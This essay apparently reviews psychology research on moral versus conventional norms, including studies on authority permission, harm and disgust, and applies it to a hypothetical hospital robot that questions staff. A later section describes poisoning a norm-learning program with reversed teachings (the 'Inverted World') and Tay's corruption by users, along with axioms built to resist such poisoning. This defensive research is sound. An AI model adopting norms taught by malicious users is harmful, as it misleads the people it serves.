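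Even with the teacher's permission, the children said "not okay" in 70 per cent of their answers about moral violations, 68 per cent of those about unequal shares and 64 per cent of those about conventional violations, differences that could easily be due to chance. Yet they rated the moral violations as clearly worse than the conventional ones, so they did distinguish between the acts. In 2020, Yucel and colleagues had found different pupil responses to moral and conventional violations, even though both kinds ended in the same scene of a woman reaching across and starting to tear up a sheet of paper. Only the earlier part of the video determined whether she was attacking someone's drawing or breaking the rules of a game.

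For a robot, the important figures are the "okay" answers, which made up 36 per cent of answers about conventional violations and 30 per cent of those about moral ones. If pyjamas at school stand for an authority-contingent norm and hitting for an authority-independent one, "yes" was only about 1.2 times as likely under the first as under the second. A "yes" from one of these children would therefore raise the robot's probability that the trolley norm is authority-contingent from 0.70 to 0.74, and a "no" would lower it to 0.68. With a loss ten times the gain, the robot would need a ratio of 4.3 to justify taking the short cut, so nine children would all have to say "yes", independently of one another. One child's answer would be useful only if the loss were between about 2.1 and 2.8 times the gain, and it would be worth at most 0.04, compared with 0.49 for the imaginary nurse.

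The study asked children only about acts they had rated as bad, which could have hidden a difference. The percentages imply that the children gave 114 answers about moral acts and 104 about conventional ones, out of a possible 120 each. But even if every missing answer had been "okay", the share of "okay" answers would be 44 per cent for conventional acts and 33 per cent for moral ones, a ratio of 1.3. The small sample of thirty children could also have hidden a difference. Treating the observed answers as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.8 to 1.7 for the ratio, so the true difference might be somewhat larger than the observed one, though probably not large enough to help the robot.

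It is harder to rule out that the children misunderstood the question or didn't take it seriously. They had already called the act bad, and some may simply have repeated themselves. Others may not have believed that a teacher would allow hitting, or pyjamas. The result is not a one-off, however. The first of two studies in *Young children do not perceive distributional fairness as a moral norm* (2022), with 96 children, also failed to find the usual difference between moral and conventional acts. Nobes and Pawson had similar trouble with their youngest respondents in London. Nucci and Turiel's preschoolers did much better, perhaps because they were talking about something they had just seen, and because the interviewer removed the rule without asking them to imagine a teacher approving of the act. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

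A hospital robot would question nurses, who can handle a hypothetical question better than four-year-olds can. The particular ratio in the 2026 study therefore matters less than the way the question can fail, which is that respondents can see the difference between two norms and still give answers that don't reveal it.

### Whose permission to ask about

The choice of authority can change the answers greatly. Nobes and Pawson describe a 1983 experiment in which Davidson, Turiel and Black asked children, "Is it all right to change this rule?" For conventions, 89 per cent said yes, and for moral rules, 18 per cent did. When the researchers asked whether "the children" could get the rule changed, 7 per cent said yes for each kind of rule. Those who said no to the second question about conventions may have meant only that children can't change them, not that nobody can.

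Nobes and Pawson tested this with 129 children aged 4 to 9 at six London primary schools. In their stories, they varied whether adults or children had made a rule, who broke it, and who wanted to change it. After each story, they asked whether it would be OK if all the children in the class, or all the grown-ups at a workplace, wanted the rule changed. The 8- and 9-year-olds accepted 73 per cent of the changes that adults made to conventions invented by adults, but only 23 per cent of the changes that children made to them.

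The table lists these figures with those from the other experiments. The ratio is the share of "yes" answers for conventions divided by the share for moral rules.

| Respondents and question | "Yes" for conventions | "Yes" for moral rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues: is it all right to change the rule? | 89% | 18% | 4.9 |
| Davidson and colleagues: could the children get it changed? | 7% | 7% | 1.0 |
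| Nobes and Pawson, ages 8–9: may adults change it? | 73% | 29% | 2.5 |
| Nobes and Pawson, ages 8–9: may children change it? | 23% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Nobes and Pawson, ages 4–5: may adults change it? | 43% | 35% | 1.2 |
| Yucel and colleagues, age 4: okay if the teacher allowed it? | 36% | 30% | 1.2 |

Only the first row passes the threshold of 4.3, and for that row the robot's question would be worth 0.08, against 0.26 with the assumed figures. The comparison is rough because all the rows except the last are about changing a rule, and a child who thinks adults may drop a rule might still dislike the act. Also, for Nobes and Pawson, the table includes only conventions that adults in the stories had newly invented. Still, Davidson and colleagues obtained ratios of 4.9 and 1.0 just by changing the question.

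Nobes and Pawson think the same thing misled Piaget. He had asked children about changing rules that belonged to their elders, and sometimes asked whether they themselves could change them. In their view, the children said no because they were realistic about their own position. When Nobes and Pawson asked about rules that children had invented, respondents thought children were as entitled as adults to change them, even though the adults in the stories outranked the children.

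Turiel and another psychologist, M. Laupa, had studied this kind of standing directly by asking children whose commands are legitimate. In their experiments of 1986 and 1993, as Nobes and Pawson summarise them, children accepted a classmate's authority if a teacher had delegated it, and thought a teacher's authority more legitimate in school than at home. The content of the command also mattered. In *Children's Reasoning about Authority in Home and School Contexts*, Laupa (1995) asked 35 boys and 35 girls in the first six grades to evaluate people of different ages and family positions who gave commands to settle a dispute about taking turns or to enforce a conventional rule. The children accepted even a younger sibling's authority if adults had delegated it. In *Mothers' and Teachers' Home and School Rules*, Tisak, Crane-Ross and colleagues (2000) asked children which of two authorities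 a child should obey, and whether an authority has the right to permit or prohibit an act both at home and at school. The answers depended jointly on the authority's status, the place and the kind of act.

An authority therefore has a say over some matters in some places, and the authority question has to name someone who has a say over the act. For the north staircase, this is the hospital manager. She has no say over another hospital's staircases, and a patient has no authority to open the north staircase. For the chart, the right person to name may be the patient. The manager ranks above her in running the hospital, as adults rank above children in a school, but that doesn't mean the manager can agree on her behalf to let strangers hear her diagnosis.

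If the robot asks a nurse only whether the manager could allow charts to be read aloud, and she says no, it may later refuse a patient who wants to hear her own results while waiting in the corridor. If it asks instead whether the act would be all right "if someone allowed it", the nurse may say yes with the patient in mind, and the robot may then accept the manager's permission, which is a much worse mistake. One way to avoid both mistakes is to ask first whether anyone could make the act all right, and who, and then ask the authority question about that person. If the nurse names the patient, the robot should look for each patient's consent rather than a change in the rule. Nobes and Pawson included a story about telling someone else's secret, but the people who wanted to change the rule were classmates or colleagues, never the person whose secret it was, so their results don't show how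 respondents would treat consent.

Even a question that names the right person can be about something other than permission. To test whether a norm depends on authority, Nobes and Pawson asked, "If no one had seen X doing that, would it have been OK?", which is about being caught. To test whether it depends on a rule, they asked about a case where nobody had told the person the rule, which invites the respondent to excuse ignorance. A nurse who forgives a new colleague for using a closed staircase on his first day hasn't shown whether they think the manager could open it.

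### Clear cases and unclear ones

These experiments are good evidence that people, from some point in childhood, distinguish clear cases of moral and conventional norms. That was enough for Turiel to refute the view that young children treat all rules alike. But a robot needs the same questions to work in unclear cases. It already has a fair idea about hitting, and would ask about the trolleys because it doesn't know what kind of norm applies to them.

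Nobes and Pawson found large differences between individual stories of the same kind, whether moral or conventional. Among the moral stories, 92 per cent of children said pushing would be wrong even if nobody had seen it, but 59 per cent said the same of refusing to share biscuits. For swearing, a convention, the figure was 79 per cent. For telling someone's secret, the story closest to reading out a chart, it was 69 per cent. Nobes and Pawson acknowledge that they might have found a clearer distinction between morals and conventions, or none, with different stories.

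They suggest that children may have thought swearing would distress people and seen sharing biscuits as a matter of personal choice. If so, the answers were sensible and the labels were too simple. Alternatively, the labels may have been right and the questions may have measured them badly. Researchers can check answers about hitting against a label everybody agrees on in advance. They have no agreed label for swearing or sharing biscuits, so they can't tell from the interview which explanation is correct.

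Philosophers have offered a defence of the questions that would avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to how chemists discovered what gold is. They started with samples that everyone took to be gold, found properties that most of them shared, and could then use those properties to identify doubtful samples. Similarly, if clear moral judgments share a cluster of features, including independence from authority and application to other places, psychologists could use the cluster to identify unclear ones. But the features must also occur together outside the schoolyard, and experiments about acts such as whipping and slavery have put that in doubt. According to the encyclopedia, whether the defence succeeds remains an open question.

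A robot can do without part of this defence, since it only has to predict whether people would still object after the rule had gone, not whether the norm is moral. To do that, it needs to know how likely each answer is for norms like the one it is asking about. Figures from clear cases such as hitting and pyjamas will probably make the question look too reliable, just as a medical test looks better when doctors try it only on people who are plainly ill or plainly well. A better check would be to record what people say about a rule, wait until someone lifts it, and see who still objects. Neither Nucci and Turiel's preschool interviews nor the London and 2026 experiments included that check.

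## Experiments in which the answers come apart

Several experiments since 2000 have separated harm, the authority answer and the elsewhere answer, which usually went together in Turiel's clear cases. If all norms against harming people were authority-independent and held everywhere, a robot could skip many questions and just check whether an act has a victim. Suppose healthcare assistants on a ward never take blood. Because a needle hurts, this robot would conclude that no manager could permit them to do it. But the manager may have reserved the job for nurses only to keep the paperwork simple, and staff would then accept assistants taking blood as soon as the manager changed the rule.

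### Harm that an authority can permit

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked 1,635 adults, recruited online, about harmful acts from adult life. Each person read two versions of one scenario, said whether the act in each was OK, and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. In one scenario, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in the first version and allow it in the second. Some people read the versions in the opposite order.

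Only 5 per cent accepted the spanking when it was forbidden, but 44 per cent accepted it when it was allowed. The pattern was the same in five other scenarios.

| Act | "OK" when forbidden | "OK" when permitted | Share of objectors who changed their answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in a training exercise | 9% | 58% | 54% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% | 44% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% | 41% |
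| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% | 14% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% | 10% |

The last column follows from the other two. At most 5 per cent of people can have accepted the spanking in both versions, so at least 39 per cent must have changed from "not OK" to "OK". They make up about 41 per cent of the people who objected when it was forbidden. A robot that inferred from the harm to the pupil that permission would make no difference would therefore have been wrong about at least two in five of those objectors.

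The respondents were unpaid volunteers with an average age of 28. In most scenarios, the order of the two versions affected the answers, and Kelly and colleagues could not explain why. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but most of the differences between the columns are too large for this to matter.

Another scenario was set in different periods. An officer finds a sailor drunk on watch and gives him five lashes once he is sober. According to a later summary in *On the Morality of Harm*, by Stich, Fessler and Kelly, about 90 per cent of people rejected the whipping on a modern American ship, but about 50 per cent accepted it on a ship of 300 years ago, when almost everybody thought it a proper punishment. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11 per cent accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent accepted in the American South.

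Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, criticised the experiment and repeated part of it. They recruited people in nearly the same way but found much less change in the answers about whipping. In the original, 41 per cent of people called whipping wrong today but fine 300 years ago, compared with 16 per cent in the replication. The share who called it wrong without an authority's approval but fine with it was 17.5 per cent in the original and 3 per cent in the replication. The results for the commandos were identical in both studies. A robot that used one of these studies to estimate how the next group would answer could be wrong by a factor of nearly six.

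The critics also objected to the choice of acts. Many people think harm is justified when it serves as punishment or military training, so permission might matter only for harms of that kind. Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook (2013), in *Authority dependence and judgments of utilitarian harm*, found a similar effect for physical abuse during an interrogation that was expected to help prevent terrorist attacks. People judged the abuse significantly differently depending on whether the military authority prohibited or prescribed it.

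Stich and colleagues replied that they had chosen such cases deliberately. They were testing the claim that people treat a harmful act as authority-independent whenever they think it a transgression, for whatever reason, so they looked for harmful acts that people might condemn for reasons other than the harm, such as disobedience. The test may be unfair to Turiel, who might never have made so broad a claim, but it fits the robot's problem well. When the robot sees that assistants never take blood, it doesn't yet know whether the pain is part of the reason.

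### Seven societies

To address the objection about justified harm, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, used plainly unjust acts, such as a man beating his wife without provocation or bribing a witness so that an innocent person is punished. They interviewed 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village, and five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia. Respondents rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing in turn that a local authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

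People in all seven societies condemned an act less severely if it happened long ago, and also if it happened far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four of the societies, and the other three showed weaker trends in the same direction that could have been due to chance. Fessler and colleagues' evolutionary explanation is that people condemn others partly to protect their own reputation and attract partners for cooperation, and gain little by condemning what strangers did long ago or by contradicting a powerful neighbour. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, which compared Seoul with Los Angeles in 2022, reports a similar softening in both cities.

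Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the data from the seven societies by counting how often people stopped calling an act bad. In each society, between 86 and 98 per cent of answers remained "bad" or "extremely bad" after the authority approved the act. Between 69 and 83 per cent of answers did not soften at all, even from "extremely bad" to "bad".

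In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied that their theory predicts milder condemnation, not approval. On average, over four times as many people softened their judgments as hardened them after an authority approved the act, and more than eleven times as many did so when the act happened far away. They also repeated their analysis with two categories, wrong and not wrong, and the effect disappeared in only one society.

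Both sides can be right, since a minority of people can change their answers in a consistent direction while most people keep theirs. The size of the effect also depends on whether one counts every answer that softens or only those that change from wrong to not wrong. In the Ukrainian village, an authority's approval softened 31 per cent of the answers but changed only 2 per cent from wrong to not wrong. In the Fijian villages of Yasawa, where the statistical model showed no reliable effect of approval, 13 per cent of answers changed from wrong to not wrong. A robot should use the changes from wrong to not wrong to predict whether people will still object after a rule change, and the softening to predict how much they will mind. In the trolley example, if the manager's permission halved the loss from upsetting relatives, from 10 to 5, the robot could act on a less reliable reply, with a likelihood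 ratio of 2.1 instead of 4.3.

The trolley calculation assumed a 10 per cent chance that a nurse says "yes, fine if allowed" about an authority-independent norm. Piazza and Sousa's figures also give a rough check on that assumption. Averaged over the seven societies, about 8 per cent of answers changed from wrong to not wrong when an authority approved the act. The match is encouraging, but the acts included rape and unprovoked battery, about which people should be surest. Some people may also have believed that approval made the act acceptable, in which case their answers were not errors.

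### What a changed answer may mean

Someone who says that whipping was all right 300 years ago may be reporting what people thought at the time rather than her own opinion. Fessler and colleagues can't rule this out for their respondents, but they think it unlikely. They note that people tend to imagine the past as more virtuous than the present, yet respondents judged past acts more leniently. They also argue that imagining a distant society's views should have made respondents more lenient about every act to a similar extent, but the effect of distance varied a great deal between acts. Neither argument is decisive, since people may well believe that a distant society tolerated wife-beating but not theft.

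She might instead be excusing the officer. Everyone around him approved of flogging, and she may think it harsh to blame him for sharing their view, even if she thinks the whipping was wrong. Kelly and colleagues asked whether it was OK for Mr Williams to whip the sailor and how bad his behaviour was, and her answer to either question could reflect how much she blames him. The same explanation fits the permission scenarios, because a teacher who spanks a pupil with her principal's permission is less to blame than one who defies the law.

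The respondent may also be picturing a different act. Piazza and Sousa suggest that when an authority approves of a man striking his wife, some people infer that the authority knows something they don't, such as another reason for what he did. They would then no longer think this violence unjust, though their judgment of unjust violence would be the same as before. Fessler and colleagues did not ask how unjust each act seemed before and after the approval, so we can't tell from their data how often this happened.

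Experiments on a related question suggest that people do fill in such details. Sarkissian and colleagues described a student who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by, and two judges who disagree about whether this is wrong. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken. Average agreement was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one came from an isolated Amazonian people, and 3.2 when one was an alien. In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) suspected that people imagined the distant judge had misunderstood the stabbing, perhaps as a ritual to which the victim had consented. They repeated the experiment with 615 adults and asked about this directly, and the replies supported their suspicion. In later studies that described the act more clearly, most people again said that one judge had to be wrong. These experiments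 tested whether people think a moral belief can be mistaken, not whether they think an authority can permit an act, but a vague description could mislead people about permission in the same way.

Better wording can distinguish these readings. Suppose the robot asks a nurse whether reading a chart aloud in the corridor would be all right if the manager allowed it, and the nurse says yes.

| What the nurse may mean | A question that would test it |
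|---|---|
| Other staff would accept it | Would you yourself think it was all right? |
| Nobody could blame someone who had permission | Leaving blame aside, would it still be a wrong thing to do? |
| The manager would allow it only if no one could overhear | Suppose strangers could still hear the diagnosis. Would it be all right then? |
| The manager would first have asked the patient | Suppose the patient had not agreed. Would it be all right then? |

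The last two questions hold the harm fixed and vary only the permission. In *The case of the drunken sailor*, Quintelier, Fessler and De Smet (2012) criticised how researchers had measured whether people apply a judgment generally, and called for changes to the elsewhere question as well. Quintelier and Fessler argue in *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies* that the findings of Kelly and colleagues held up in that study once the researchers had removed the confounds in the original scenarios. Their critics dispute this. Careful wording has not yet reliably eliminated the effect.

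The robot shouldn't always hold the harm fixed, though. If the manager checks that a corridor is empty before she gives permission, her permission is good evidence that reading the chart there will hurt nobody, and a nurse can sensibly take this into account. The robot needs to find out whether the nurse says "yes" because of the permission itself or because it suggests that nobody will be hurt, since the same "yes" would be dangerous under a manager who never checks.

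Asking whether an act violates somebody's rights would not settle whether a norm depends on authority either. In 2009, Sousa and colleagues proposed that people treat a harmful act as authority-independent and general if they think it involves injustice or violates a right. Stich and colleagues objected that some rights are themselves local and revocable. When they wrote, 15-year-olds could hold a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and New Zealand's parliament could have taken the right away. If the proposal covers only irrevocable rights, they argued, it amounts to little more than the claim that people reason consistently, since anyone who thinks a right irrevocable should also think that no authority can permit its violation. In the hospital, visitors may have a right to stay until eight in the evening only because the manager grants it, whereas many people would think she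 could not take away a patient's right to privacy. If a nurse says that an act violates a right, the robot still has to ask whether anyone could take that right away.

### Spitting in a glass

In the opposite case, people can still condemn an apparently harmless act after an authority has allowed it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols described a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. By Turiel's account, table manners are conventions, so the hosts' permission should make this acceptable. But when Nichols asked whether it would be OK if the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their food or drink, people answered much as they did about hitting. According to Kelly and colleagues, American children also thought such disgusting acts wrong in other places, but college students did not. The students' answers therefore fitted neither the moral pattern nor the conventional one.

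Nichols explained this by proposing that people learn all sorts of rules from those around them, and treat a rule as more than a convention if breaking it arouses a strong feeling, such as disgust or distress at someone's suffering. In a second experiment, people who were less easily disgusted were more likely to accept the spitting once the hosts had permitted it. A result from Kelly and colleagues fits this theory badly. They asked about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, and 74 per cent found this OK in a foreign culture, while 56 per cent found it OK among a group in northern California. If strong disgust made people apply a norm everywhere, the two figures should have been about the same.

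Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009), whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thought Nichols had overlooked the effect on the other guests. They repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill's act had negatively affected anyone. 71 per cent of respondents said it had affected others at the table, and these people were more likely to say that Bill shouldn't spit even with the host's permission. The researchers then tested the role of disgust again, but gave people the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story, so that thinking about Bill could not influence their replies. This time, people's judgment of the harm predicted whether they would still condemn the act if no norm forbade it or if another country accepted it, but their sensitivity to disgust did not.

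This is fairly strong evidence that many respondents did not regard the spitting as harmless, which helps explain their answers. The host can waive the rules of the house but can't accept discomfort on the other guests' behalf, just as the hospital manager can't consent for a patient. This doesn't account for the 29 per cent who saw nobody affected. A researcher could ask whether Bill may spit in his glass when he dines alone, to find out whether a respondent objects to the spitting itself or to its effect on others.

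Harm does not explain every case. In a 1991 study, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked American high school and college students about incest. Many gave answers that fit the full moral pattern: incest was wrong, it would be wrong in other countries, and its wrongness did not depend on the law. But according to the encyclopedia, they typically cited psychological normality, the biological or religious order, or custom, rather than harm or injustice. The researchers chose not to call these judgments moral, reserving the word for clear cases of harm, unfairness or violated rights. In a 1993 study by Nucci and Turiel, Orthodox Jewish children thought that no authority could change certain religious rules, but did not apply those rules to everyone. Similarly, the staff who run a hospital's kosher kitchen may think that a manager's permission does not make it acceptable to mix the dishes there,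 but not mind if other kitchens mix them.

### Rules that are costly to change

The psychologists Dahl and Waltzer describe two puzzles about conventions. If conventions are simply up to an authority or a group, people should be willing to accept almost any convention, yet they say that some should not be adopted. People also sometimes judge it wrong to break a rule after the authority has dropped it. Dahl and Waltzer's solution is that changing a convention can itself have drawbacks, so people may see a rule as a convention that can be revised and still think a particular change is a bad idea.

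Hospitals have many rules of this sort. Suppose staff call "code blue" for a cardiac arrest, though "code green" would have worked equally well. If the manager announced one morning that each ward could choose its own colour, a nurse might still say it was wrong to shout "green", because half the team would not come. She objects because people's habits and expectations change more slowly than the rule does, not because she thinks blue has any special authority over her.

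Someone who thinks a norm is entirely conventional can therefore still answer "no" to the authority question. The robot can check for this by asking about the day after the rule changes and about a year later, when everyone is used to the new rule. If a nurse objects to "code green" only on the day after, she is worried about the transition, but if she objects to reading out charts at both times, she is worried about the patient.

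Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) drew a related distinction between kinds of harm. In the encyclopedia's example, torturing a puppy would hurt it even if the whole community approved, whereas wearing pyjamas to school upsets people only because they expect something else. The distress of relatives when a trolley rattles past could be of either kind. Distress caused by the noise will remain whatever people come to expect, but if families merely take the trolley as a sign of disrespect, they may stop minding once it is routine. To tell which it is, the robot would have to ask why the relatives are upset, and a nurse might not know.

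Differences in seriousness can also make moral and conventional norms look more different than they are. In most of the classic interviews, the moral violation was also the more serious one, since hitting a child is worse than chewing gum. In a study presented in 2002, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker used moral and conventional violations that children thought equally serious. According to the philosopher David Shoemaker, the children then no longer distinguished the two by whether they depended on a rule, and tended to call the conventional behaviour more obligatory. This is weak evidence on its own, because the study was a conference paper and this report relies on later philosophers' accounts of it. Seriousness also can't fully explain the authority answers, because the four-year-olds in the 2026 study gave nearly the same ones about acts that they did not think equally bad. But anyone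 testing a robot's questions should compare a grave convention, such as the emergency code, with an equally grave moral norm, because comparing the staircase with the patient's chart might show only that staff care more about one than the other.

### Keeping the answers apart

The findings so far include most of the combinations that the standard classification has no place for.

| Norm and respondents | All right with permission? | All right elsewhere? | Is harm involved? |
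|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a schoolmate, most children | No | No | Yes |
| Wearing pyjamas to school, most children | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spanking a pupil, at least 41% of objectors | Yes | Not asked | Yes |
| Spitting in one's glass, American students | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Certain religious rules, Orthodox Jewish children | No | Yes | No |
| Incest, many American students | No | No | Not the reason given |

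These exceptions bear on the natural-kind defence of the task, which compares moral judgments to gold. The philosopher Victor Kumar, who developed it, holds that the features of clear moral judgments need only occur together reliably, not always, so a few odd results about etiquette or religion don't refute it. Stich thinks the results on whipping and similar acts are a more serious problem because they concern harm, which is supposed to bring the other features with it. Stich's critics reply that once people agree an act is unjust, the features do mostly occur together, and the low rates of reversal in the seven societies support them.

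Even when people's answers about a norm are only loosely correlated, one answer is still good evidence about the others. If a nurse tells a robot that an act hurts patients, the robot should raise its estimate that the norm is authority-independent, and it might skip the authority question if little depends on the answer. But it should not record the norm as "moral" and fill in answers to questions it never asked. A robot that consulted the record a year later could not tell whether the nurse had said that permission wouldn't make the act acceptable or the robot had guessed it.

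It should instead store each answer separately and leave blank the answers to any questions it has not asked. For the trolleys, the record might say that a nurse thinks it is wrong to have them in the relatives' room, that the manager's permission would not change this, and that she would see no problem with them in another hospital. The record should also name the people she thinks would suffer, here the waiting families, and give her reason, which is that equipment rattling past looks callous to people expecting bad news. The four standard questions cover most of this. The system only needs to add a question about who would be affected, and Royzman, Leeman and Baron's results suggest that this is worth the nurse's time.

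Staff members' answers about authority may predict what they will do after a rule change, even if those answers do not define morality, but the prediction depends on what they meant. A nurse who said "yes" because she would not blame anyone who had permission may tolerate the robot's short cut but still dislike it. If she instead said "yes" because she assumed the manager would first move the families elsewhere, she will object when the robot goes through while they are still there.

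As with the cracked steps, recording the reason helps when something changes that nobody asked about. Suppose the hospital gives the relatives a new lounge upstairs and stores linen in their old room. A robot that had recorded only the word "moral" would keep taking the long way round that room. If it had also recorded the nurse's reason, it could recognize that the families she was worried about had moved, and ask her whether the trolleys may now go through.

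## Built systems: norm learners and programs that ask questions

To keep a nurse's answers separate in this way, a robot needs a format for norms and a method for revising them when people disagree. Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus, of Northwestern University, have built a program with both. They also gave it a version of the moral/conventional task, in which the program took the child's role.

### Learning norms from what people say

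*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that reads sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom" and turns each into a norm frame, a record with slots for a behaviour, its context, an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a prevalence (how often people do it). In the hospital, a frame might hold "pushing a trolley", "relatives' room", "impermissible" and "never". Because evaluation and prevalence have separate slots, the program can record both that people sometimes steal and that they should not. It could also record that staff rarely use a staircase although nobody minds if they do.

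The program treats each statement as evidence, using Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory in which support can go to a set of possible answers as well as to a single one. A statement adds 0.9 of support to the evaluation the speaker gave and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, since no speaker is fully reliable. If one nurse says the robot should not push trolleys through the relatives' room and another says it may, the program multiplies the supports together.

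| | "It may": optional, 0.9 | Uncommitted, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "It should not": impermissible, 0.9 | Contradiction, 0.81 | Impermissible, 0.09 |
| Uncommitted, 0.1 | Optional, 0.09 | Uncommitted, 0.01 |

It then discards the contradiction and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In symbols, for two bodies of evidence m₁ and m₂,

m(C) = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B) / (1 − K), summed over all A and B whose overlap is C,

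where K is the contradictory part, here 0.81. "Impermissible" and "optional" each end up with 0.47, and 0.05 stays uncommitted. The support for an answer is its belief, and adding all the support that doesn't contradict it gives its plausibility. The program accepts an answer if the midpoint between the two is at least 0.9, so after hearing these nurses it accepts neither.

If a third nurse also says "should not", the midpoint for "impermissible" rises to 0.91 and the program accepts the norm. A majority of one is always enough, so with 51 nurses against the trolleys and 50 for them, the midpoint is still 0.91, though most people would conclude that the ward has no agreed norm. The program gets this wrong because it treats every statement as independent and equally reliable, and assumes there is one right answer.

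Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that stated a norm or a frequency and 135 that did neither. It built a frame for all 100 and for only four of the others, and correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned from the sentences. The researchers wrote some of the sentences themselves and simplified others, so this tested reading comprehension in easy cases.

For the hospital robot, the format has a more serious gap because it has no slot for who could change the norm. If the manager lifts the rule about trolleys, the program records her announcement as one more statement with a weight of 0.9, and a nurse's earlier "should not" cancels it out. The program cannot represent that the manager can end a norm she made with one sentence, or that staff would still object to some other things even if she allowed them a hundred times.

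### The Inverted World

A program that accepts whatever people tell it will also accept what malicious people tell it. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Within 15 hours it was posting abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day. In Olson's view, such a program holds correct moral beliefs only if it happens to have good teachers.

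Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, therefore gave their program five moral axioms that no teaching could override. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources. The fifth makes helping others obligatory. The program uses a large store of general knowledge to connect particular acts to the axioms. To evaluate kicking a dog, for example, it finds that a dog counts as an agent, that kicking an agent is a way of harming one, and that harming is impermissible. It then rejects any claim that kicking dogs is fine. If it finds no connection to an axiom, it accepts what people say.

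For the test, they took 133 descriptions of transgressions from published studies, 40 moral and 93 conventional, and reversed the verdict on each. In this "Inverted World", people say that one should hit others, talk back to teachers and eat with one's fingers. They trained two versions of the program on these statements, one with the axioms and one without, then asked each version about the 109 different acts in the set.

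| | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions the program kept | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral duties to act that it kept | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Reversed conventions that it adopted | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The axioms worked for prohibitions and hardly hindered the program from learning conventions. It blocked the reversal of only one convention, the rule against talking back to a teacher, which it had linked to harm.

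The axiom about helping mostly failed, for a logical reason. If harming people is impermissible, so is every particular way of harming them. But an obligation to help people doesn't require helping everyone in every possible way. So when the Inverted World's inhabitants taught that one should not help an injured person, nothing in the program contradicted them. This would be a major weakness in a hospital, where many of the most serious norms are duties to act, such as fetching a nurse for a patient who has fallen.

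The perfect score on prohibitions is less impressive than it looks, because where the published studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, the researchers relabelled it to agree with their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the knowledge store by hand. Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), reports the same scores for seven axioms, now including bans on lying and breaking agreements, and mentions 120 facts and 20 rules added to the store. The test is good evidence that the program can follow a connection somebody has already given it, but it doesn't show that the program would recognise harm in an act its makers had not prepared it for.

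### Who answered the authority question

This experiment uses training on reversed statements in place of the authority question. A psychologist asks a child to suppose that somebody allowed hitting, whereas Olson and Forbus taught the program that hitting is obligatory and then checked what it believed. The statements came from no particular authority, and no person answered an authority question at any stage. The results therefore show how far one program's beliefs resist contrary teaching, but not how often nurses would tell a hospital robot "yes, fine if allowed", or what such an answer predicts.

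Resistance is desirable only if the axioms match what people would still object to. The experiments on harm suggest that people often stop objecting once an act is permitted. Many people who objected to the spanking of a pupil accepted it once it was permitted, but an axiom against harm would rule it out in both cases. It would also rule out healthcare assistants taking blood, whatever the manager decided. Olson and Forbus discuss a similar case, in which a surgeon has to cut a patient to cure her. They argue that the resulting contradiction is useful because it identifies a moral dilemma. But few patients or surgeons would see a dilemma in an operation the patient has agreed to.

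Olson raises a deeper objection to his own approach. Axioms also come from people, so building them in may only give the people who wrote them a higher status than those who teach the machine later. He replies that the axioms should be so abstract that they depend little on any one society's outlook, but he leaves the objection open. In 2025 he still listed this as a problem, along with the difficulty of ensuring that the axioms are correct and the over-strict verdict on the surgeon.

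The objection seems right about where the axioms get their authority. For the program, the norm against harm depends on the programmers' authority. That may be acceptable for a short list of acts that no user should be able to unlock, since somebody has to write the list and a known author is easier to hold to account than a crowd on Twitter. It works poorly for the trolleys, because the programmers know nothing about them.

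Answers to the authority question could fill that gap. A norm frame could have an extra slot recording who, according to the people questioned, could make the act acceptable. For the north staircase, the slot would contain the manager, so her announcement would end the norm at once. For the charts, it would contain the patient, so the manager's announcement would change nothing, however often she repeated it. Staff could still revise the entry if they changed their minds. The robot would then keep the norm about charts despite the manager's announcement because of what people on the ward had told it, and the programmers' axioms would be needed only as a last safeguard.

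### Programs that choose questions

Programs that question people about moral matters have existed since at least 2023. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues trained one to ask about the circumstances of an act. The program builds on Delphi, a language model that judges everyday behaviour. If a user mentions lying to a friend, the program might ask why, because lying is usually wrong but may be acceptable if it protects the friend's life. In training, the program received a larger reward the more Delphi's verdicts differed between possible answers to its question. Human judges found its questions more relevant and informative than those of rival programs.

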